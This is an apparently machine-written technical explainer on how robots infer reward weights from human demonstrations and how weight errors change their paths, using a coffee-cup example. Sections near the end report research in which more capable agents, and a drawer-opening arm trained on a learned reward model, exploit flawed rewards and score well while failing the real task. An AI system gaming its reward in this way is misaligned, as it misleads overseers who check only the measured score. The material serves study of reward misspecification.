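# How Wrong Reward Weights Change a Robot's Path: Learning What People Want from Demonstrations

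## How a robot turns reward weights into a path

A reward function gives a number to each thing a robot might do, with higher numbers for behaviour that people want. Many robots use one to plan their movements. The robot measures a few properties of each possible path, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and takes the path with the highest total. Engineers can set the weights by hand, or the robot can estimate them from people's demonstrations of the task. Estimating them from demonstrations is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behaviour by assuming that they are pursuing that reward. If the weights are wrong, the robot may still plan and move precisely, but along a path that the person does not want.

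### Trajectories, features and weights

A robot arm might have to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop in the way and a person sitting to one side. A trajectory, or path, is the sequence of positions the arm passes through during the task, usually written ξ. Software stores it as a list of waypoints. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a version of this task in which every trajectory has 21 waypoints. Each waypoint records the angles and positions of the arm's joints and the positions of nearby objects.

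A feature is a measured property of a trajectory that a person may care about. Merker and colleagues use the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Three features are enough here: the path's length, its exposure to the laptop, and its exposure to the person.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, offer a convenient definition of exposure. They draw a sphere of fixed radius around the laptop. A waypoint inside the sphere adds the radius minus its distance from the laptop, and a waypoint outside adds nothing. Exposure is the sum over all waypoints. Suppose the radius is 0.4 metres and a one-metre path runs straight over the laptop, with six waypoints 0.2 metres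 apart and the third directly above the laptop. Ignoring height, the distances are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres. The waypoints therefore add 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, for a laptop exposure of 0.8. Eight waypoints at 0.3 metres from the laptop also total 0.8, so a long pass at a moderate distance can have the same exposure as a short pass directly overhead.

A reward weight says how much a feature counts. Writing Φ(ξ) for the list of feature totals along a path and θ for the list of weights, the cost of the path is

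C(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ).

The robot looks for the path with the lowest cost. Reward is the negative of cost, so the calculation is the same whether a paper describes it as maximising reward or minimising cost.

Suppose the arm has three paths to choose from. Path A goes straight over the laptop, path B goes around the laptop on the person's side, and path C makes a wide detour around both. Suppose the person's true weights, which describe what they want, are 1 for length, 2 for laptop exposure and 2 for person exposure.

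| Path | Length | Laptop exposure | Person exposure | Cost under the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 2.8 |
| B, on the person's side | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 + 0.2 + 1.4 = 2.9 |
| C, wide detour | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2 |

The person wants path C, although it is the longest of the three. The weights set how much each feature counts relative to the others, and here one unit of laptop exposure counts as much as two metres of travel. Path C is 0.8 metres longer than A but has 0.7 fewer units of laptop exposure. That reduction counts as much as 1.4 metres of travel, so C's total penalty is 0.6 lower.

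This ranking depends only on the proportions between the weights. Weights of 10, 20 and 20 would multiply every cost by ten and still rank C first. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) explain geometrically that the direction of the weight vector matters but its length does not. They also explain that researchers still use a plain weighted sum, even though more flexible functions are available, because people can understand it, it keeps the computation manageable, and designers can put any nonlinearity into the features. For example, the laptop penalty is flat outside the sphere's radius and rises inside it, but the total cost is still a weighted sum.

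### From the cost to the movement

A real robot arm can take infinitely many paths, so it needs a planner, a program that searches for a path with high reward. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues use TrajOpt, which solves a series of simpler approximate problems and checks for collisions along the way.

Planning decides where the arm should go, and a separate controller makes the motors follow. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that works this way. Its planner finds the best trajectory under the current estimate of the weights. Its controller then pulls the joints towards that trajectory much as a spring and damper would, so a person can easily push the arm aside. If the estimate doesn't change, the arm returns to its planned path once the person lets go. A more accurate controller would not fix a path planned from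 the wrong weights, because it would only make the arm follow that path more closely.

This division of labour is common but not universal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose planner produces new trajectories about ten times a second while its flight controller corrects the motion about two hundred times a second. It also describes newer systems that learn to map camera images and other inputs directly to actions. These systems may have no explicit reward weights to inspect or repair. When a robot does have them, an engineer can trace an unwanted path back to particular weights.

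### The noisy-rational model of human choice

To learn weights from people, a robot needs an assumption about how people's preferences affect their actions. People guiding a heavy arm by hand are not exact enough to always follow the path with the highest reward. If the robot made the simplest assumption, that they always do, a single clumsy demonstration would rule out the true weights.

Most of the work on this problem uses a softer assumption, the noisy-rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model. It states that a person chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). With a finite list of paths,

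P(ξ) = exp(−β C(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β C(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every path ξ′ the person could have chosen. The number β says how closely the person's behaviour follows the modelled cost. At zero the choice is random, and each of the three paths has a probability of one third. As β grows, the probability gathers on the cheapest path.

For the coffee cup with β = 1, the exponentials for A, B and C are 0.061, 0.055 and 0.111. Dividing each by their total of 0.227 gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.24 and 0.49, so a person with these weights would pick their preferred path only about half the time. With β = 5, the probability of C rises to 0.93, leaving 0.07 for A and B together. Under the model, the odds of choosing one path over another depend on the difference in their costs, so a person often makes mistakes that add little cost but seldom makes ones that add a lot.

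The formula describes only the person. The robot's own planner takes the highest-reward path it can find under its estimated weights, rather than choosing among paths at random. Estimation methods use the formula in reverse, looking for weights that would have made the observed demonstrations probable.

Multiplying β by a number changes the predicted choices in the same way as multiplying all the weights by that number. For example, weights of 1, 2 and 2 with β = 5 predict exactly the same choices as weights of 5, 10 and 10 with β = 1. We therefore cannot tell from demonstrations whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the length of the weight vector at one, which lets them compare values of β across sets of weights.

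The noisy-rational model came to robotics from the study of choices between separate things. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, which says that the probability of choosing an option equals its share of the total desirability of all the options. The model suits trajectories poorly because many of them are nearly the same. In an online study, the researchers asked people to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The model predicted that the share going left would drop to 23% because there were more options on the right, but 41% went left.

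The same thing happens with the cup. At β = 1, adding a near-copy of path A to the list lowers the model's probability for C from 0.49 to 0.39, though nothing about the person has changed. Roboticists still use the formula, partly because it tolerates imperfect demonstrations and partly because it has worked in practice on mobile robots, cars and robot arms.

### Why infer the weights at all

People often know what they want but cannot put it into numbers, so asking a person for the three weights may not work. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could confidently write down the weights for driving well. Engineers with this problem adjust the weights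 until the behaviour looks right. Shi and Knox report that even experienced practitioners mostly work by trial and error, and that their reward functions can still rank behaviours differently from the way people do.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people tune reward weights for simple grid worlds and for a seven-joint arm moving near a person and fragile objects. In the grid study, 30 participants moved sliders until the robot reproduced a path they had seen. They sometimes looked for one set of weights that suited five scenes together, and sometimes tuned each scene separately and let software combine the answers. Across the two studies, tuning scene by scene took 51.4% less time on average and produced 69.8% less regret in new scenes. Regret is the true cost of the path the robot chose minus the true cost of the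 best one available.

In the grid study, the researchers showed participants what to aim for. Participants still found it hard to choose weights that produced that result in every scene, because a change that fixes one scene tends to break another. Pointing at path C, or guiding the arm along it, is much easier than specifying that laptop exposure should count twice as much as length.

A robot could also copy the movement without learning a reward. Behaviour cloning does this by learning a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, directly from demonstrations. It works as long as new situations resemble the old ones. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, a copied path C may lead straight over it. A robot with the right weights measures the features again in the new scene and plans a new path. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning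 Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the methods differ because imitation learns which actions go with which situations, whereas a reward captures why an action is desirable. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a policy cloned in one environment can behave meaninglessly in another.

Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That description fits the true reward but may not fit an estimate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that demonstrations from a single fixed environment narrow the reward down only partly, so the estimate transfers only to environments that are similar in the relevant respects. Suppose the laptop was always directly in front of the person during the demonstrations.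 Keeping away from one would then mean keeping away from the other, so the robot could not tell how to divide the weight between them, and the division would not affect its path until someone moved the laptop.

### Four faults

An unwanted path can have several causes, and they call for different repairs.

A robot can measure the right features but give one of them too much or too little weight. Merker and colleagues describe a person who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot then carries the cup level but too close to the laptop.

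**A feature is missing** when the person cares about something outside the robot's hypothesis space, the set of all rewards it can consider. If the arm measured only length and laptop exposure, B and C would differ only in length, and no positive weights could make it prefer C. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that such gaps are inevitable because nobody can list in advance everything that may matter to a person.

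A robot can learn a weight for a feature the person does not care about, such as the distance to an apple on the table, when the demonstrations happen to vary with that feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) attribute such weights to spurious correlation.

Even with the right features and plenty of demonstrations, a robot can infer the wrong reward if its model of the person is wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the robot is so mistaken about which options the person had that it moves towards the opposite of the true reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that even small biases in the human model can, in contrived cases, cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they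 consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

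## How an error in the weights changes the path

An error in the weights matters only if it changes the robot's path. Making all the weights too large by the same factor does no harm, because only their proportions affect the ranking of paths. An error in the proportions can change the path, for example if the robot gives the person too little weight compared with path length.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) describes a common measure of such errors, the angle between the true and estimated weight vectors. The angle is zero whenever the weights are in the right proportions. However, it does not depend on which paths are available, so the same angle can be harmless in one scene and harmful in another, whereas regret measures the harm directly.

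### A limit on regret

Regret, again, is the extra true cost of the robot's path over the best one. Writing θ* for the true weights and θ̂ for the estimated ones,

regret = θ*·(Φ(chosen) − Φ(best)).

The robot chose its path because no other path was cheaper under the estimated weights, so

θ̂·(Φ(chosen) − Φ(best)) ≤ 0.

Subtracting this quantity from the regret cannot make the result smaller than the regret, which gives

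regret ≤ (θ* − θ̂)·(Φ(chosen) − Φ(best)).

*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) uses the same step for any problem in which a program estimates costs and then picks the lowest-cost option. The right-hand side multiplies the error in each weight by the difference between the two paths in that feature. If the paths have the same laptop exposure, an error in the laptop weight adds nothing.

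Before we know which path the robot will choose, we can put an upper limit on the regret using the largest distance between any two paths' feature lists. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) proves a limit of this kind for the average over many problems. In the coffee task, the feature lists of A and C are the furthest apart, at 1.06, so a weight error of length 0.1 can cause a regret of at most 0.1 × 1.06 = 0.106.

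This limit depends on the scene. If every feature total were ten times larger, the robot would make the same choice, but the regret would be ten times larger. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so they could not guarantee a robot's performance without knowing where it would work. The limit also assumes that the planner finds the best path under the estimated weights. If it chooses a path that scores 0.1 worse under those weights, the regret can exceed the limit by up to 0.1.

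### Paths that shift gradually

Suppose the arm has to put the cup down somewhere on a one-metre line between two people, who both want it close to them. One sits at position 0 and the other at position 1. If x is the cup's position, the robot minimises

w₁x² + w₂(x − 1)².

Setting the derivative, 2w₁x + 2w₂(x − 1), to zero gives x = w₂/(w₁ + w₂).

If both true weights are 1, the best position is 0.5. If the robot estimates the second weight as 1.2, it puts the cup at 1.2/2.2 = 0.545, which is 4.5 centimetres too far along. The true cost rises from 0.500 to 0.504, so a 20% error in one weight causes a regret of 0.004, less than 1% of the cost.

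The regret is so small because the true cost is almost flat near its lowest point. This cost is 0.5 + 2(x − 0.5)², so the regret is twice the square of the cup's displacement. For a small weight error e, the displacement is about e/4 and the regret is about e²/8. Halving the error from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the regret from 0.0041 to 0.0011, a little over a quarter of what it was.

The limit on regret follows the same pattern. When the weight error shrinks, the chosen position moves closer to the best one, so both factors on the right-hand side shrink. Here the limit is 0.0087, about twice the actual regret.

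### Separate routes

The coffee robot can only switch abruptly between its three paths. Suppose its weights for length and laptop exposure are correct and only its person weight, p, is wrong. Its estimated costs are 2.6 + 0.1p for A, 1.5 + 0.7p for B and 2.0 + 0.1p for C. Path A always costs 0.6 more than C, so the robot chooses between B and C. Their costs are equal when p is 0.833.

| Estimated person weight | Estimated cost of B | Estimated cost of C | Path taken | Regret |
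|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.50 | 4.00 | C | 0 |
| 2 (true) | 2.90 | 2.20 | C | 0 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.10 | C | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.06 | 2.08 | B | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | B | 0.7 |

Halving the person weight does not change the robot's path. Just below a weight of 0.833, the robot switches from C to B, and its regret jumps from 0 to 0.7. At an estimate of 0.8, the weight error is 1.2 and the two paths differ by 0.6 in person exposure, so regret can be at most 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. This limit exceeds the actual regret by 0.02, which is how much better B scores than C under the estimated weights.

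The laptop weight has less room for error. If the other two weights are correct, the robot switches to A once its estimate of the laptop weight falls below 1.14, which gives a regret of 0.6. With the length weight fixed at 1, every combination of a laptop weight above 1.14 and a person weight above 0.833 leads to path C. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) calls a set of weights that all give the same path an equivalence region.

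Overestimating the person weight does no harm here because no path has less person exposure than C, but overestimating a weight can do harm in other tasks. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes a simulated robot that has to press a button. When the researchers greatly increased the penalty for collisions, an existing learning method produced robots that avoided the button. Another method, which began by searching for good trajectories, still learned to press it under the same penalty. The task was therefore still possible, but the high penalty had made a good solution harder to find. A wrong weight can thus interfere with the search for a path as well as change which path scores best.

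A robot that can move continuously may still follow only a few distinct kinds of path. Wilde and colleagues sampled 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car that could steer and accelerate by any amount while driving near another vehicle. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. They also tested five other scenes, where the second vehicle started from different places. The path error in the original scene predicted the path error in the new scenes much better (correlation 0.92) than the weight error did (0.28).

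### Averages over many scenes

A jump of 0.7 is consistent with the limit on regret, under which a small weight error can do only a little harm. The jump occurs at an estimate of 0.833, which is a large error when the true weight is 2. When the robot wrongly takes B, its regret is 0.6 times the distance from 0.833 to the true weight. If the true weight were 0.9, an estimate of 0.8 would still lead the robot to B, but the true costs of B and C would be 2.13 and 2.09, so the regret would be only 0.04.

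Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues develop this idea for problems with many options. They treat each list of weights as a point in space and divide the space into regions, so that all the points in a region make the same option best. The regions are cones, because multiplying a list of weights by a positive number never changes which option is best. On the boundary between two neighbouring regions, the two options are equally good.

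A small error can change the choice only when the true weights lie close to a wall, where the wrong option is only slightly worse than the right one. Over many problems with smoothly varying costs, a smaller error changes the choice less often and does less harm when it does. Average regret therefore grows with the square of a small error, as it does when a path shifts gradually. The researchers checked this with two million random cost vectors for each of three sets of options, shaped like a triangle, a pentagon and a cube. Average regret grew as the error raised to a power between 1.98 and 2.02, close to the predicted 2. The match was worse for larger errors.

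Hu and colleagues give a simple example. A program chooses a number between −1 and 1 and pays that number times a price, which is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 for each problem. It should choose −1 when the price is positive and 1 when it is negative. If it always underestimates the price by 0.1, it chooses wrongly in 5% of problems and loses an average of 0.1 in those. Its average regret over all problems is 0.005, half the square of the error.

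For a robot, the person's weights stay the same while the scenes change. The argument still holds if the difference in true cost between the best routes varies smoothly from scene to scene. A robot that does the same task at the same table every day does not benefit from this averaging, and if its estimate is on the wrong side of a wall, the person bears the same regret every day.

### A missing feature as a weight of zero

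If a robot does not measure a feature, it plans as if that feature had a weight of zero. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who wants a robot arm to keep cups close to the table, but the arm's cost function does not include distance from the table. Demonstrations cannot change this zero weight, but they can distort the other weights, as a later section explains.

If person exposure is missing and the other weights are correct, the coffee robot takes path B, with a regret of 0.7 against a limit of 1.2. In another scene, the same omission might do no harm. If something blocked B, the robot would choose C over A because C scores better on length and laptop exposure alone, and its regret would be zero.

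*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something the person cares about out of the robot's objective is bound to end badly. It describes the world as a list of attributes that the person wants more of. For the coffee cup, one attribute could be distance from the person. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can only increase one attribute by reducing another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The robot receives a proxy, a stand-in for the person's utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

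They prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its bound, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this makes the person worse off. It assumes that the utility, the proxy and the use of resources all vary continuously and rise with every attribute they depend on. It also requires that, for any level of utility, however low, the states that the resources allow and that are at least that good form a compact set, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. A compact set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction, so changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that the resources don't allow or that has low utility.

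If the collection is compact for every level of utility, the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to the chosen level or lower, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This happens for every proxy that leaves something out, however the robot optimises it. If the collection is not compact for some level, the robot can maximise at least one proxy without this guaranteed loss. The researchers show that diminishing returns are enough to make the collection compact, given further conditions on how utility and resource use add up.

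Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that the lower bounds can determine whether maximising a proxy leaves us worse off. In one example, utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. If we maximise happiness alone, we end with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if we start with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if we start with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, but in the second, beauty cannot fall far enough to leave us worse off. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy can do harm under those too.

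An arm with three routes does not fit the theorem. It cannot accept slightly more exposure to the person for a slightly shorter path, because there is no path between B and C. The harm is also limited. The true costs of the three paths range from 2.2 to 2.9, so no set of weights can cause a regret above 0.7. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a summary of the reviewers' opinions, was positive overall but included a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

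An arm that can bend its path freely comes closer to the theorem's assumptions, since it can shorten its path by a centimetre by passing slightly nearer the person. Even then, a path with a fixed number of waypoints has a maximum exposure, so the loss cannot grow without limit. Neth proposes a condition, Minimal Balance, that does not require unlimited losses. It holds when every best state keeps at least one missing attribute above its lower bound. When it holds, maximising the proxy cannot reach a best state if doing so pushes all the missing attributes to their lower bounds.

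### Better optimisation of the wrong reward

A better planner can make a wrong reward more harmful. Suppose the person feature is missing and the coffee robot's planner finds only A and C. The robot takes C, and its regret is zero. If a better planner also finds B, the robot takes B because B has a lower cost than C under the wrong reward, and its regret rises to 0.7.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied this effect in 2022 in four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID-19 response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents on wrong rewards and varied model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the wrong reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly past a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

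Researchers have since studied this problem much more in language models than in robots. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to score robot behaviour, says there has been little work on how far a robot can optimise a learned score before the score stops tracking the task.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticHack* on a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained it in simulation with Robometer, a model that scores the robot's success from camera images. Robometer had a similar gap, although it does not use a weighted sum of a few features. It barely distinguished the requested drawer from another one. Given a success and an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, it ranked the success higher only about 54% of the time.

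The researchers then tested each kind of training on a real arm, with 120 trials for each. Before training with a reward, the arm succeeded in 10.8% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 8.3%. After training with Robometer, it succeeded in 17.5% and opened the wrong drawer in 24.2%. After training with a reward for completing the task, as recorded by the simulator, it succeeded in 20.0% and opened the wrong drawer in 10.0%. The wrong-drawer rates for the two rewards differed by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the effect on the real arm is uncertain.

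Pan and colleagues saw true reward fall, but here wrong-drawer failures became more common while the success rate rose, so an engineer who checked only the success rate would have missed them. Luo and colleagues explain that most failed attempts achieve little and score low, whereas opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher. Training therefore replaces low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

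They applied this explanation to another task, in which a simulated robot had to stack one particular cube while a decoy stood nearby. Before training, they predicted in which of three arrangements training would make the robot stack the decoy more often. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. The share did not rise in the other two.

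## Recording demonstrations and computing the weights

A person who wants the arm to take path C can demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues describe doing this by steering the arm remotely or by guiding it by hand while its motors support its weight. The software records the joint angles, works out where the cup was at each waypoint and adds up the features, so a demonstration of C becomes the three numbers 1.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An estimator then looks for weights that explain those numbers, and the planner finds the best path under the new weights. If that path is still wrong, the person can give another demonstration.

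Exposure is a sum over waypoints, so every recording needs the same number of them. Otherwise a person who moved the arm at half the speed would seem to have accepted twice the exposure.

### Repeating a scene and changing it

We assume for now that the person always takes the best path. With the length weight fixed at 1, the person's choice of C over A shows that the laptop weight is above 1.14. It could be 2 or 200, and more demonstrations of C would not rule out either value.

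Suppose someone rearranges the table so that B is blocked and the detour is 2.2 metres long. Under the true weights the detour costs 2.6 and A costs 2.8, so the person still takes the detour, and the laptop weight must be above 1.71. In another arrangement the detour is 2.6 metres long and costs 3.0, so the person goes over the laptop, and the weight must be below 2.29. Together, these two demonstrations narrow the laptop weight to between 1.71 and 2.29.

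Repeated demonstrations of one scene are still useful when a person is inconsistent, because they show how often the person takes each path. But the robot cannot learn how much exposure is acceptable until it sees the person accept some. If C is the only demonstration, the robot has no evidence that the person minds a long path, which affects every estimator below.

### Making the demonstrated behaviour optimal

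Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the set of all rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal, and then chose one reward from the set. The basic version assumes a finite number of states and a known policy for the demonstrator. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it in full. Let r list the reward of every state, let P\* hold the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrated actions, and let γ, a number below 1, discount later rewards. The long-run reward from each state is then

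v = (I − γP\*)⁻¹ r.

The demonstrated actions are optimal if (P\* − Pₐ)v ≥ 0 for every alternative action a, where Pₐ holds the probabilities of moving between states under that action. These conditions are linear in r. Among the rewards that meet them, the method chooses the one that maximises

Σ (value of the demonstrated action − value of the next-best action) − λ Σ|r|,

where both sums run over the states and each reward has to stay within fixed limits. The second term favours rewards that are zero in most states. Standard linear programming software can solve the whole problem. Ng and Russell also gave a version for demonstrators whose behaviour is known only from sample trajectories.

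The conditions alone are not enough to determine the weights, because a reward that is the same in every state makes all behaviour optimal. Maximising the lead over the next-best action excludes that answer, but this is a rule of thumb, and the person's preferences may not be that strong. For the three coffee paths, with weights between 0 and 1 and a small penalty, the same idea gives weights of 0 for length, 0.86 for laptop exposure and 1 for person exposure. Length gets no weight because path C is the longest, so any weight on length would reduce its lead. A robot with these weights would take a detour of any length to avoid even slight exposure. If the penalty λ is above 0.32, the best weights are all zero.

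Zhu and colleagues warn that the method is also likely to return a reward of zero when the demonstrator pursues several conflicting goals in turn. They address this by dividing the demonstration into segments and estimating a separate reward for each. When they tested the original method on a 16-by-16 grid with a consistent demonstrator, the estimated reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means identical proportions. The best actions under the two rewards agreed in 94% of the states.

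### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without finding the true reward. The robot only has to behave so that its average feature totals, μ, match the demonstrator's, μ_E. For any weights θ,

|θ·μ − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖,

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. If the totals match, the right-hand side is zero, so the robot and the demonstrator have the same average cost under every possible set of weights, including the true one. If they match only approximately, the difference in cost is small. The true weights of 1, 2 and 2 have a length of 3, so a mismatch of 0.1 changes the cost by at most 0.3.

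The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is below a chosen tolerance.
3. Otherwise, plan the best policy under those weights and add it to the list.

At the end, an engineer can pick a policy from the list, or the robot can choose one at random before each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the demonstrator's.

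Suppose the person demonstrates C and the algorithm starts with A. The weights that put C furthest ahead of A are −0.75, 0.66 and 0. The best path under these weights is C, so the totals match and the algorithm stops. The robot now takes the right path, but its weights reward long paths and leave out the person. If someone moved the laptop, planning with those weights could produce a very bad path. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may not recover the true reward and that their guarantee depends only on matching the features.

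They also prove how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the demonstrator's averages. With three features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 2,900. Guiding an arm by hand that many times would be impractical, but this is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer demonstrations may be enough in practice.

Different behaviours can also have the same averages. Suppose half the demonstrations follow A and half follow C, giving averages of 1.4, 0.45 and 0.1. The robot could match these averages by alternating between A and C, or by always taking a fourth path, D, with those totals. The algorithm has no rule for choosing between the two.

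### Requiring a margin over worse paths

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for the smallest weights that make each demonstration clearly cheaper than the alternatives. Written with costs, their method minimises

½‖θ‖² + c × (total slack),

subject to the condition that, for each demonstration and every alternative path ξ,

θ·Φ(demonstration) ≤ θ·Φ(ξ) − L(ξ) + slack.

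The loss L(ξ) measures how far a path departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. The further a path departs, the higher its cost must be. The slack lets a demonstration miss this target, with a penalty set by c.

To find the weights, the software subtracts the loss from the cost of each path and runs the planner. If the planned path differs from the demonstration, the software raises the weights of the features that the planned path has more of and lowers the weights of those it has less of. It then shrinks all the weights slightly and repeats. Suppose the coffee robot's length, laptop and person weights are 1, 2 and 0, and the loss is 1 for A and B. The reduced costs are 1.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 2.0 for C, so the planner returns B instead of the demonstrated path, C. Before shrinking, the person weight rises by 0.6 times the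 step size and the length weight falls by 0.5 times the step size. The laptop weight stays the same because B and C have equal laptop exposure.

Without slack, this process approaches weights of about −1.0, 0.28 and 0.83, which again favour long paths. Ratliff and colleagues prevent negative costs by resetting any negative weight to zero, which would give 0, 1.43 and 1.67 here.

The method is designed to combine demonstrations from several maps with different starting points and destinations, and was tested on route planning for outdoor robots. After training on one example path that kept to a road, the planner followed roads in a part of the map it had not trained on. After training on an example that stayed among trees, it planned paths through the trees there too. A trainer also labeled regions of a map as having low, medium or high cost. Although the trainer had already seen the cost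 maps learned from demonstrations, the paths planned from the labels were worse than those planned from the learned maps.

The method has trouble with inconsistent demonstrations. If a person takes A once and C once in the same scene, no weights can make each path score clearly better than the other. The slack allows a compromise, but the method does not give a probability for either path.

### Maximum entropy

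*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) returned to feature matching and added a rule for choosing among behaviours with the same averages. The rule selects the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy, which is the one spread as evenly as the averages allow. In the example with path D, it gives A, C and D a probability of one third each if we leave B aside.

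This rule leads to the noisy-rational formula. The weights that match the averages are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. When actions have predictable results, the problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving the weights cannot get stuck at a false optimum. Each step changes the cost weights by

step size × β × (expected features − demonstrated features).

Suppose the person demonstrates C, the current weights are 1, 2 and 0, and β is 1. Paths A, B and C cost 2.6, 1.5 and 2.0, so the model gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.52 and 0.31. Averaging the features with these probabilities gives the expected values below.

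| Feature | Expected | Demonstrated | Change in weight | Weight after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.40 | 1.8 | −0.40 × step size | 0.60 |
| Laptop exposure | 0.22 | 0.1 | +0.12 × step size | 2.12 |
| Person exposure | 0.41 | 0.1 | +0.31 × step size | 0.31 |

Expected exposure to the person under the model was higher than in the demonstration, so the person weight rises. The probability of C rises to 0.40, but B still has a slightly lower weighted total, at 1.21 against 1.33. After a second step, the weights are 0.26, 2.22 and 0.58, and C has the lowest total, so the robot would choose it. A third step would make the length weight negative.

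The formula does not limit how large the weights can grow. The expected features can equal those of C only if A and B have zero probability, but finite weights give every path some probability, so larger weights can always bring the expected features closer to those of C. For example, multiplying the true weights by 10 raises the probability of C from 0.49 to 0.997.

One solution is to subtract a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that this is equivalent to allowing for some error in the demonstrated averages. Bobu and colleagues instead fix the length of the weight vector and choose β from a limited list. When they gave their method a perfect simulated demonstration, the most probable answer had the highest β on the list. The size of the weights, or of β, then depends on the limit the engineer chose. If the person had taken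 C eight times and A and B once each, finite weights could match the averages exactly.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns, and learned one set of weights for all destinations. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The method predicted at least 90% of the route correctly in 53.0% of trips, compared with 46.6% for maximum margin planning.

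The formula still has two weaknesses. It is only an approximation when actions have uncertain results, and it requires summing over every path the person could have taken.

### Keeping a probability for every set of weights

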